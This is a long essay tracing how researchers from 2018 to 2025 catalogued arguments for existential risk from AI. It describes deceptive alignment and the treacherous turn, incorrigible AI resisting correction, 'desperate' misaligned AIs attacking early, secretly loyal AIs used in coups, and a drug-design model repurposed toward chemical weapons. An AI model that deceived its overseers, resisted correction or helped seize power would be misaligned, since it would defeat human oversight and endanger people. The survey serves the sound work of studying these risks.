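Kokotajlo had hoped for something much more ambitious, a website where the risks did not overlap and each had a catchy name, a short explanation, a plausible example and links to further reading. Dai said he was too easily distracted to maintain the list long term, so he invited Kokotajlo to take over and asked the administrators of the site hosting the post to let him edit it. Kokotajlo was then listed as an author, which he joked would motivate him. He later reported that it had not, and that he had made only one or two edits.

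There were other obstacles besides lack of time. Years later, when a reader offered to build the website, Kokotajlo thought the material first needed a different form, perhaps a gigantic Venn diagram. The reader made a simple prototype and wanted to give each risk its own page, but did not know how to show the connections between the risks. Dai had suggested turning the list into a graph once it contained everything important, but people kept finding things to add.

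Others later built parts of what Kokotajlo had in mind. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) arranges the sources in a diagram, which its author called a quick attempt and did not find fully satisfying. Grace and Nathan Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) is closer to the website. It names and briefly summarizes each argument, but it has only ten entries.

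## Two maps of the debate by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, 2019–2020

Wei Dai's list never became a graph, but Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah were able to publish one on 15 August 2019 by leaving out most of the risks. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the disputed beliefs behind one kind of fear, that an AI might work against humans. Other writers had already described many arguments for AI risk, but few had explained why someone would favour one over another.

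### How the boxes and arrows work

Each hypothesis box contains a question, such as whether current machine learning techniques will scale up to human-level ability. Arrows lead from the boxes to other questions, scenarios in which AI goes wrong, and possible research approaches. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", where "Defer" is for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. An arrow means only that one thing is evidence for or against another, so a reader can accept one box and still reject the box it points to. The map leaves out premises that few AI safety researchers disputed, such as the orthogonality thesis.

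One path starts at "Agentive AGI?", the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. Cottier and Shah had no formal definition of "goal-directed", but used it for behaviour that carries over to new situations and involves gathering power and resources.

If a reader answers yes, such an agent would look for a way around every safeguard and may have reason to deceive people, so a catastrophic failure could be overwhelmingly hard to foresee. A reader who also expects a discontinuity, which would leave developers little chance to correct their mistakes, reaches the scenario "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", in which a system far more capable than people resists correction. The matching research approach is "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", which aims for something close to a mathematical proof that a system is safe. Cottier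 and Shah associated this line of thought mainly with MIRI.

If AI is still an agent but progress is gradual, developers can experiment on weaker agents first, which makes it more practical to aim for a "corrigible" system, one that tries to help its overseer. Such a system would try to learn what the overseer wants and to keep any subsystems it builds aligned, so small errors in its own alignment would tend to shrink. The research approach becomes "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go", and the danger becomes a "Creeping failure" like those in Christiano's two stories.

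A reader who changes the other answer to expect no single agent also has more reason to rely on feedback loops, because failures should be easier to notice. Two people can therefore favour the same research for different reasons, and an argument that persuades one may not persuade the other.

### A jump to AGI and a jump from AGI

Cottier and Shah used separate boxes for two kinds of discontinuity, a jump *to* AGI and a jump *from* AGI. The first would probably come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a sudden increase in resources, and the second from a system improving itself. They complained that published work had not clearly distinguished the two, and thanked Garfinkel for pointing out that the distinction could matter.

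The distinction matters because someone can expect either jump without the other. If AI approaches human level gradually and then improves explosively, people will already have many powerful systems and some experience of their faults when the explosion begins. If AGI arrives suddenly but then improves slowly, people will be surprised but will have time to respond.

Cottier and Shah reported that a large proportion of the AI safety community still expected some kind of discontinuity, but that this proportion had apparently fallen significantly in the previous few years. They named Christiano's and Grace's writing as a key influence. They cited no survey, so their account was an informed impression, and they couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had arrived with different views.

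### Does a rational AI have to have goals?

Shah himself objected to a common argument for answering yes to "Agentive AGI?". The argument assumes that a powerful AI will not let others drain its resources. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the same fruit and less money. An agent with consistent preferences avoids such traps. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few intuitive axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. People concluded from this that a powerful AI would pursue a goal, and would therefore seek power and resist being switched off.

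Shah accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), a podcast episode, he gave the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. One can always write down a utility function over complete histories of the universe that makes this behaviour optimal:

u(history) = 1 if the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 otherwise

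The robot maximises this function perfectly and does not seek power. If somebody smashes it with a hammer, another utility function ranks breaking at that moment as the best outcome. Any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises a utility function. The argument works only for a narrower class of utility functions, such as simple ones, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those.

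Shah told the podcast's host, Lucas Perry, that he had spent half a year believing the argument. The other guest, the MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris, said he too had been wrong to find it persuasive, but he thought it unfair to imply that the early case for AI risk was therefore bad. Shah thought people had probably had good reasons all along but had written down worse ones.

He thought the better reason was about engineering. Running a company or making policy seems to require a system that keeps learning and finds new methods, and the only way anyone knows to build one is to give it goals. Shlegeris added that developers who search through many possible programs for a good tool may end up with an agent by accident. Shah agreed. His criticism is therefore compatible with expecting goal-directed AI, but as a prediction about what people will build, which the theorem can't guarantee.

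### Eric Drexler's AI services

Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single agent. In this model, specialised systems compete to perform different tasks. Together they can do anything a general system could, including developing new services. Some do AI research, so AI still speeds up its own progress, but the improvement is spread across many systems and none has to rewrite itself.

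Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, explains the model by comparing AI services to people, who can learn many trades but usually practise one. Shah, for example, specialised in AI research rather than plumbing. An AI service might likewise be able to learn almost anything but be competent at only a few tasks, because specialising is efficient.

Critics replied that one system trained as a whole would eventually outperform a collection of parts. Cottier and Shah set out the trade-off under "Modularity over integration?". Separate systems can specialise, but they share information badly and face the principal-agent problems that Hanson had raised against Christiano. The human economy favours specialists, though perhaps only because brains are small. In favour of integration, researchers had recently succeeded in training single systems to do a whole task from start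 to finish, and human minds seem more integrated than modular. One defender of Drexler's model answered that people had once feared, for similar reasons, that firms under capitalism would grow too large, and that this had not happened.

Even if services come first, somebody may still build an agent, because agents are more efficient or easier to think about, or because people like the idea of a human-like machine. According to Shah's review, the traditional risks are less likely in Drexler's model, but other risks that emerge from many interacting services may be greater.

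### What the map left out

A commenter pointed out that the map covered only accidents and had no boxes for people misusing AI or for AI making nuclear war more likely. One of the map's creators replied that the choice partly reflected personal interest, and that too little had been written about those dangers to map them in the same way. The commenter agreed that the literature was thinner, but thought one reason was that people often wrote about "AI existential risk" when they meant only accidents.

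The commenter also said the map lacked a box for whether AI researchers will be careful. Testing and correction work only if developers fix the cause of a problem, not just the symptom. The map's creator agreed that researchers' carefulness was a crux, and it had already come up in the AI Impacts interviews.

In October 2021, another reader started rebuilding the map in software that could attach probabilities to it, and found that some arrows were missing. For example, no arrow led from AI services to feedback loops, though better tools should help people notice and correct mistakes. One of the map's creators had already said that a different connection was left out because it was not strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow can therefore mean either a weak connection or none, which makes the map a poor basis for calculating probabilities.

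### Shah's review of 2018 and 2019

Shah's review maps the debate in prose. He chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He thought of the articles as a graph in which closely related ones were connected, and arranged the text to follow those connections, so its order doesn't show what he considered most important. He left out authors' names so that readers could judge the ideas without relying on who had proposed them.

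The review spends only a few sentences on the lists of arguments for AI risk. Shah wrote that it was unclear how an outsider should interpret them. The large number of possible sources of danger might be evidence for the risk, but the fact that researchers believed different arguments and had different ideas of what success would look like might be evidence against it. Hanson raised the second possibility in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), when he challenged people worried about AI to say what percentage of those who agreed with them did so for the same reasons.

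Dai had stressed that disaster could come by several separate routes. Shah argues in his review that there are also several separate ways to avoid it: there may be no problem, researchers may solve it after early failures show them what is wrong, or people may agree not to build unaligned AI. The two views are compatible, because each route to disaster may have several safeguards.

Despite all the disagreement, Shah thought AI safety researchers generally accepted a broader argument for their work:

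1. Superhuman agents need not treat humans well, just as humans need not treat gorillas well.
2. People should therefore have a good technical reason to expect that such agents will treat humans well.
3. Nobody has such a reason yet.

This argument doesn't depend on utility functions or a discontinuity, and it doesn't imply that disaster is likely. People with very different estimates of the danger could therefore all accept it, just as someone who thinks an aeroplane is probably sound can still refuse to board until an engineer has inspected it. But the argument is about superhuman *agents*, so anyone who shares Drexler's doubts has reason to question how far it applies. It also doesn't settle when to start looking for the technical reason, which was Hanson's main concern.

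### The AI Impacts interviews

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed several researchers it had picked for their relative optimism about AI. Shah's newsletter summarised four of the conversations, with Christiano, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Shah himself. Gleave and Shah were doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Agreement among the four doesn't show what the whole field believed, because they were chosen for their optimism.

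According to the Alignment Newsletter, they were all relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier to solve once people knew more about it, and expected machine learning researchers to try to solve it. Three of them gave figures, which measure different things:

| Researcher | Without extra safety work | With it | What the figure measures |
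|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about 10% | about 5% | share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk |
| Shah | about 10% | about 5% | chance of extinction or another existential catastrophe |
| Gleave | 60–70% | 30–40% in the median case | chance that advanced AI poses a significant risk of harm |

Christiano started from the assumption that developers will try to build AI that does what people want, and then considered arguments for doom. He took the treacherous turn seriously, but thought it would lead to doom only if several "saving throws" failed, a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There may be no problem, a little effort may be enough to solve it, or people may refuse to build dangerous systems. He gave each a decent probability, and any one would be enough to prevent doom.

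*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) listed Christiano's disagreements with MIRI. One concerned human evolution, the usual analogy for inner misalignment. Christiano thought that if people tried to breed animals slightly smarter than themselves, they could probably make the animals friendly and docile too. He also set a lower bar for success, which was to leave the next generation of intelligent systems at least as well placed as humans had been, rather than to guarantee that every future AI would be aligned.

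He also did not see the lack of a solution so far as strong evidence that alignment is hard, since he thought clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable or provably impossible. Shah replied in his newsletter that alignment is not a clean problem, because nobody can state it without vague ideas such as "trying to do something".

Shah gave his estimate in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) and called it extremely rough. It covered only extinction caused by AI working against humans. He was optimistic mainly because he expected gradual progress to produce smaller failures first and researchers to fix them properly. He also expected AI to become easier to understand as it improved. A classifier trained on a narrow set of images can rely on patterns that people would never use, but a system dealing with the whole world will probably need human concepts such as objects,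 causes and deception. Researchers might then be able to find the part of a network that detects deception. Shah said this was mostly intuition.

Shah's optimism depended heavily on gradual progress. He gave a 70% chance of doom if there was a discontinuity, though he was much less certain of this figure than of his others. He told Perry in 2020 that his 10% estimate assumed a gradual takeoff, and that he was 95% confident of one if AGI arrived within a couple of decades, or 80% if it took three to five decades. Combining these figures gives a total risk of about 13% in the first case and 22% in the second, but the calculation is rough because the figures come from separate conversations. Shah also expected that five hours with someone from MIRI would make him think a fast takeoff more likely.

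Gleave was an unusual optimist. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he gave about a 10% chance that safety is as hard as MIRI believed, in which case there was probably nothing anyone could do. He gave a 20–30% chance that developers would almost certainly solve the problem without special effort. In the remaining 60–70%, current safety work might make a difference.

Gleave found the weakest step to be the one from a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to the death of humanity. Such a system would have to outwit everyone together, not just one person. It would start without property or legal protection, and its opponents would know a lot about how it worked. He said he would worry more if it turned out that a clever, malevolent human could kill everybody.

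Gleave thought discontinuous progress extremely unlikely, but he considered one way Drexler's services could produce it. A complete set of narrow systems might be far more powerful than half a set, so adding the last few could cause a jump. He doubted this would happen, because people could usually do the missing tasks themselves in the meantime.

Hanson gave no probability of disaster and mainly argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He accepted that a sudden takeoff would justify early work, because even if AI was two centuries away on average, there might be a one-in-200 chance of it arriving next year. But he thought progress was rarely so "lumpy". In every academic field, he argued, the few most cited papers receive only a fairly small share of citations, and the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps. He noticed that people were moving away from the sudden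 scenario, but he had heard fewer other reasons for starting early.

Hanson compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. The comparison depends on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away. He accepted that building up a field makes sense once the time needed to do so roughly matches the time left, so by his own reasoning his objection would fail under a much shorter forecast. Shah also disagreed with Hanson about how lumpy AI progress would be. He thought most human skills rest on a few underlying abilities, such as learning from culture, so once AI has those abilities at near-human level, it may overtake people at many tasks almost at once.

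### Warning shots

Much of this optimism relied on "warning shots", failures serious enough to alert people but not to destroy them. Shah expected people to catch weaker systems trying to deceive them, and Christiano said seeing a non-catastrophic treacherous turn would make him more worried.

A warning shot helps only if people respond well. As evidence that they would, Shah cited the great deal of work researchers produced on fairness once they noticed that AI systems could be unfair. He acknowledged that companies had kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. A commenter on his newsletter thought people in machine learning tend instead to apply random fixes until something seems to work. The fairness example shows that researchers will study a visible problem, but it is weaker evidence that companies will hold back a profitable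 system until somebody solves the problem.

Shah thought nobody would want to race, because getting slightly further ahead is worth little compared with even a small increase in the chance of extinction. The commenter who had asked for a box about careful researchers mentioned the common objection that an institution would bear only part of the harm from extinction, while everybody else, including future generations, would bear the rest.

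Shlegeris accepted that there might be warnings but doubted they would help much. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, against Shah's 5%. In his example, developers first build a system about as capable as a dog, then one as capable as a human, and then one as capable as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Some methods that control dogs don't work on people, and if a problem appears only in superhuman systems, nobody can test a solution on weaker ones. Shlegeris therefore thought doom was very likely even in a gradual takeoff unless researchers found alignment methods that put little burden on developers, and he gave them about a 30% chance of doing so in time. Shah replied that being able to test methods on weaker systems at all would still make people much safer.

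Bergal observed in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that much of the optimists' reasoning was not technical. She thought economists and sociologists were better suited than AI safety experts to judge whether researchers will stop to fix a broken system, or whether progress comes in small steps. She also found that many of the people AI Impacts interviewed did not understand MIRI's views well. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with their critics once they had funding. Christiano said that most people who tried to follow the dispute understood only one side.

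## What the inventories covered and what they missed

No inventory covers the whole debate, but together they contain eight argument families. Seven describe a route from advanced AI to lasting harm, while the eighth, large impact in general, does not specify one. In the table, "argued" means that an inventory gives at least some reasoning for or against a family, and "named" means that it only mentions the family.

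The column for Garfinkel combines the 2018 talk, the 2020 interview and online thread, and the undated slides *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which cite work from 2019. The column for Adamczewski follows the extended summary of his essay. Shah's review has no column because it has only a few sentences on lists of this kind.

| Argument family | Garfinkel | Ngo | Adamczewski | Dai | Cottier and Shah |
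|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive takeover | argued | argued | argued | named | argued |
| Gradual misalignment | named | argued | argued | named | argued |
| Wrongly learned goals | argued (2020) | argued | absent | named | argued |
| Misuse | named | argued | argued | named | absent |
| War and instability | argued | named | argued | named (2021) | absent |
| Value erosion | argued | absent | argued | named | named |
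| Lock-in and philosophical error | argued | argued | named | named | absent |
| Large impact in general | argued | argued | absent | absent | absent |

Only explosive takeover and gradual misalignment appear in every column. Half of the absences are in Cottier and Shah's column. They left these out deliberately, because they were mapping only the fear that AI might work against humans. Dai's list mentions almost everything in the table but argues for none of it, though some items link to posts that do.

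### Where one family ends and another begins

Several of these marks depend on how the categories are defined. Ngo has no entry for value erosion, even though in his third argument any company or country that slows down to align its AI loses out to its rivals. The harm in that argument still comes from AIs whose values differ from people's, whereas value erosion needs no such AI. It could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, as long as owners who asked for anything except growth went bankrupt. Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* makes the same distinction, describing value erosion as competition that leaves humanity essentially powerless, though nobody explicitly loses control to an AI.

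Stable totalitarianism is harder to place. Ngo put it under misuse, because somebody uses AI to seize and keep power. Clarke put it under "AI-enabled dystopia", together with value erosion and a "lame" future in which people permanently settle for something mediocre. He separated the three using a distinction from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A small group imposes totalitarianism on everyone else, nobody wants the result of value erosion, and people choose the lame future themselves. A commenter still thought totalitarianism belonged under long-term misuse.

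Researchers also disagreed about the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division focuses too much on the last step before the harm, when someone misuses a system or the system behaves in unintended ways. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective by examining how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the way people build and use it.

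Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still debate, this helped start a war that few leaders wanted. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators had at first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Either better engineers or different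 pressures might have helped.

The inventories contain examples of structural risk but not the general idea. Garfinkel had already talked about AI undermining the balance of power between countries, and Dai's list begins with too little time for safety work, perhaps because of a race, and too little global coordination. Some of the people compiling inventories were in contact with those writing about the general idea. Zwetsloot commented on a draft of Adamczewski's essay, which dates from the same month as his own article with Dafoe, and he and Dafoe thanked Garfinkel for his help.

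This does not call for a ninth row in the table, because structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk, as Whittlestone and a co-author explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives, and a flood of AI-written misinformation could have both malicious authors and structural causes. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help.

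A commenter was frustrated that even this account called the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. A legal scale raised in the same discussion runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. On that scale, much of what the inventories treat as accidents could count as recklessness or negligence.

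### Sotala's combinations

Similar lists existed before these inventories. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions a table of failures that Yudkowsky drew up in 2003 and a taxonomy that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2015. A reader told Ngo that his post should have referred more to earlier writing. Ngo could think of no obvious omission except perhaps parts of *Superintelligence*, and the reader suggested a paper by Kaj Sotala on the many separate ways AI could cause a disaster.

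Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, broke the classic story into parts and gave alternatives for each, rather than listing complete arguments. An AI might gain its power through a takeoff of its own, a collective takeoff of many systems, a few dangerous abilities, or a gradual shift. It might escape, its makers might release it, or it might stay officially confined while people do whatever it recommends. There might be one AI or several, and they might have enough power to rule the world or only enough to cause a catastrophe. These choices alone give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Many make little sense, but the method produces scenarios that none of the inventories contains.

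In one scenario, which Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems of modest ability. Each system would prefer to wait until it was stronger, but a rival might move first. So each attacks early, even though it expects to fail, because it expects its chances to be worse later. People contain the attacks only after catastrophic damage, which Sotala defined as serious harm worldwide with at least ten million deaths.

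A failed treacherous turn would alert people to the danger, but Sotala argued that it could also weaken institutions and make cooperation harder, so the next out-of-control system could do even more damage.

He also questioned the focus on superintelligence. A system that was extremely good at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people might be able to take over the world even if it were ordinary at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the published chapter, adds that such abilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Dai's list did not include narrow AI as a route to mass destruction until 2021.

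### Learned optimisation

In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "mesa-optimisation". They asked when training would lead to inner misalignment and described deceptive alignment, a version of the treacherous turn in which the system behaves well during training so that nobody changes its goal.

The inventories covered mesa-optimisation. Ngo mentioned the "inner optimiser problem" five months before "Risks from Learned Optimization" was published. Dai's fourth item, from March, reads only "inner optimizers". Cottier and Shah gave mesa-optimisation a box in August, and a commenter pointed out that people were trying to replace the older name.

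Before the paper, the inventories listed the argument about learned goals but supported it with little more than the example of human evolution. They did not explain which kinds of training make learned goals more likely, or connect the problem to the treacherous turn in a way that would let researchers look for it in a neural network.

### ARCHES and the machine economy

Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers already interested in preventing human extinction. Their main concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the world in a way humans could not stop. It might be a single system or many, and it need not be as intelligent as a human. Prepotent AI is misaligned if humanity would not survive its deployment.

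Critch and Krueger sorted the ways this could happen with a series of questions about the developers:

1. Was no single team responsible for building the AI?
2. If one was, did it fail to recognise that the AI was or would become prepotent?
3. If it did recognise this, did it fail to recognise that the AI was misaligned?
4. If it knew both, did someone or something deploy the AI without its permission?
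5. If not, the team deployed it voluntarily.

Every deployment of misaligned prepotent AI must fall under one of these headings, so the list is complete in a way that Dai's could never be, but only for that kind of disaster. Critch and Krueger explicitly left out weapons that people might invent with AI's help and futures in which humanity survives but does not flourish, both of which Ngo and Dai had covered.

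The first question concerns a danger that the inventories barely covered. In Critch and Krueger's example, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Neither group has reason to work on making a dangerous AI safe, because neither has built one.

An economy could do the same on a larger scale. Autonomous corporations might first replace human ones in finance or manufacturing, perhaps because idealistic people want those industries to be more efficient, and then move into mining, oil and forestry. If together they could keep the economy running and growing without people, humans would have no bargaining power. Although no one had decided to hand the Earth over to them, the corporations might then make it uninhabitable through their waste and use of resources.

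The last step relies on what Critch and Krueger called the human fragility argument. Most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a system that transforms the Earth without trying to protect people will probably kill everyone too. Garfinkel's example of an aeroplane with ten windows, from an interview published a month later, is a good reply to a careless version of this argument, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Critch and Krueger partly anticipated the reply, writing that the danger depends on which systems people are likely to build, and therefore on how hard people try to build safe ones. When the system is an economy that no one designed, it is less clear who would try to make it safe.

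Ngo had noted that aligning many AIs with many people is much harder than aligning one with one, and Dai added a similar item in June 2019. Critch and Krueger explained why the one-to-one case would not last. Outsiders would want a share of any powerful system, its creators might disagree about how to use it, buyers would pay for copies and rivals would imitate it. They compared the possible results to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. They acknowledged that people had sometimes coordinated well without special technical tools, as when governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem.

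The inventories omit two of the social conditions that ARCHES describes. One is enfeeblement, in which people rely on AI so much that they grow physically or mentally weaker and mismanage dangerous technology they have inherited. The other is a breakdown in discussion of the risk. Too many false alarms could make people stop listening, the subject could become a party-political issue, or researchers could keep their ideas secret for fear of helping someone build something dangerous. Garfinkel had also worried about the quality of the discussion, but his concern was that people might come to believe bad arguments, not that a disaster might result.

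### Later classifications

Later writers had the advantage of seeing AI become widespread. Clarke published his classification in 2022. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used four categories: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*. AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI* (2023) mainly covers concerns other than existential risk, but a few of its entries could be existential.

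The table compares their risks with the inventories. A "seed" is an item that contains part of the idea. Dates matter for Dai's list because it kept growing after the other inventories were finished.

| Later risk | Source | In the inventories |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Clarke; Hendrycks and colleagues | Seed: destructive weapons in Ngo's fifth argument; Dai's item 34 (2021) is closer |
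| Deliberate release of uncontrolled AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Seed: Garfinkel's 2020 remark about groups that want to destroy the world |
| Stable totalitarianism | Clarke; Hendrycks and colleagues | Had it: Ngo's fifth argument |
| Accidental escalation in automated war | Clarke; Hendrycks and colleagues | Seed: Garfinkel's argument from instability |
| Natural selection among AIs | Hendrycks and colleagues | Seed: Dai's item 24, on which AIs outcompete others |
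| Organisational failure | Hendrycks and colleagues | Lacked it |
| Damage to public reasoning | Clarke | Seed: Dai's items 15 and 16, on corrupted values; had it from October 2020 (item 33) |
| A permanent "lame" future | Clarke | Had it: Dai's item 18 |
| Threats between AIs that lead to suffering | Clarke | Had it: Dai's item 19 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues | Seed: Dai's item 23; Garfinkel's slides |
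| AI-enabled coups | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Seed: Ngo's fifth argument; Dai's items 28 and 30 |
| Overreaction to AI | AI Impacts | Lacked it |

The clearest gap in the inventories is organisational failure. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated it with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle. An AI company with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous system, let someone steal it or suppress its employees' concerns. The closest entries in the inventories were Dai's on coding errors and Ngo's on large projects without enough oversight. Cottier and Shah's map had no box for whether researchers would be careful.

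This omission was serious because much of the optimism in the AI Impacts interviews depended on developers noticing small failures and fixing them properly. AISI's misconfigured tasks and OpenAI's slow discoveries in 2026 suggest that nobody can assume they will.

A stranger gap in the inventories is overreaction to AI. AI Impacts listed the possibility that a frightening but limited disaster would provoke a revolt against AI so extreme that civilisation collapsed, though it gave no argument that this was likely. Still, a complete list of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe should presumably include the ways people might respond to it.

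It is harder to judge whether the inventories covered the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less power to resist. This can happen without any AI plotting against people. Dai listed the outcome in one line, as item 23: "Gradual loss of influence due to insufficient competitiveness of humans & human-aligned AIs".

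Garfinkel's slides come much closer to describing the mechanism, under the heading "bad attractor state". He first observed that societies with similar technology tend to have similar institutions. Foraging societies mostly decided by consensus and rarely used forced labour. Farming societies were hierarchical and often used it, while industrial societies are often democratic and rarely use it. If industrial economies favour democracy because they depend on ordinary people's work, democracy may not last once AI does the work and enforces the law. Farming arguably made people worse off for thousands of years, so the next change may not be an improvement.

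Garfinkel also suggested that stronger global institutions might help if technology shaped institutions in the past only because societies were competing, as in his account of farming. At least one inventory author had therefore already outlined the argument that Kulveit and colleagues developed. Those colleagues included Krueger, who had described the machine economy in ARCHES.

The inventories anticipated less of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Ngo had written that automated surveillance and enforcement could make a regime impossible to overthrow, and Dai's list gained two items on concentrated power. These describe what a regime could do once it had power, or why power might end up in few hands. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about how someone could seize it. Leaders could use obedient AIs to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. AI systems used throughout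 the government or army could be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could have sole access to systems better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. None of the inventories considered secret loyalty or the possibility that the people running AI companies might seize power.

### Names without arguments, arguments without weights

Some inventories omit a family entirely, but more often they are incomplete because they name a family without explaining why anyone should expect it. Of the 40 cells in the first table, 8 are "absent" and 12 are "named".

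The inventories left much work to do on misuse, for example. Ngo gave the danger of AI-designed weapons a couple of sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues later described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the skill and access to create new pathogens, and argued that AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude.

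Nielsen added that safeguards may be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also argued that "understand the world as well as possible" is a fairly clear target for an AI developer, whereas people will keep disagreeing about which true answers are too dangerous to give.

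These arguments are better than any in the inventories, but they don't establish that misuse would be an existential catastrophe. Someone would still have to turn a list of molecules into a weapon, or make and spread a pathogen. Nielsen called the best objection the one that governments could control laboratory equipment and screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. He thought these controls would work in the short term but might fail if AI produced new dangers faster than institutions could adapt.

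The inventories are incomplete in a third way, because none assigns a probability to each family. Garfinkel and the researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed gave overall figures, or figures for AI working against humans, which don't help someone choose between research on misuse and research on value erosion. Later works give little more guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some of the catastrophes they described are more likely than others and that some are incompatible, but did not say which to expect. Critch and Krueger said explicitly that they were not arguing that extinction was likely.

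Assigning weights is hard because a single disaster can belong to several families. Suppose two companies race to build a powerful AI, one of them skips its security checks, and an employee gives the system a secret loyalty and uses it to take over a government. This disaster would involve misuse, competition, organisational failure and perhaps lock-in. Someone who gave each family a share of the total risk would have to count the disaster several times or choose one cause arbitrarily. It would make more sense to estimate how much the risk would fall if people solved each problem, as Dai later did for alignment.

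### Whose reasons went into the lists

The acknowledgements show that the inventories came from a small circle of people. Shah gave feedback on Ngo's post and Adamczewski's essay and co-wrote the map. Garfinkel, Ngo and Drexler helped with both the essay and the map, and Dai commented on a draft of the map. Because they were reading each other's drafts, the overlap between their lists is much weaker evidence that the lists were nearly complete than it would be if they had worked independently.

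Ngo drew on conversations at a conference about making AGI beneficial, whose participants probably already took the subject seriously. Dai's additions came from readers of a forum about AI alignment. Garfinkel discussed machine learning researchers outside the community, but mainly to report that many found the classic argument implausible and hadn't written down why. The inventories therefore contain few of these researchers' objections and almost none of their reasons for concern.

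Such reasons probably existed. Critch and Krueger quoted a 2016 survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI risks, and only 12% wanted less. This does not contradict Garfinkel, since a person can reject the paperclip story and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster. But the survey did not record respondents' reasons for their estimates.

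It also found large regional differences that the researchers compiling the inventories, who worked mostly in Britain and the United States, were poorly placed to notice. Asian respondents expected such machines in 30 years, and North American respondents in 74 years. Timelines affect several of the arguments, including Hanson's objection to starting work early.

The inventories also left out people whose main concern was the harm AI was already doing. Some of these critics reject the focus on extinction. Timnit Gebru, for example, questioned in 2023 whether extinction deserved serious attention. AI Impacts' list, which drew on replies to a social media post by Grace, includes biased decisions in courts and hiring, mass unemployment, inequality, the electricity used by data centres and the loss of meaning if AI does everything better than people. It also describes how bias can reinforce itself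 when developers train the next system on data shaped by a biased one.

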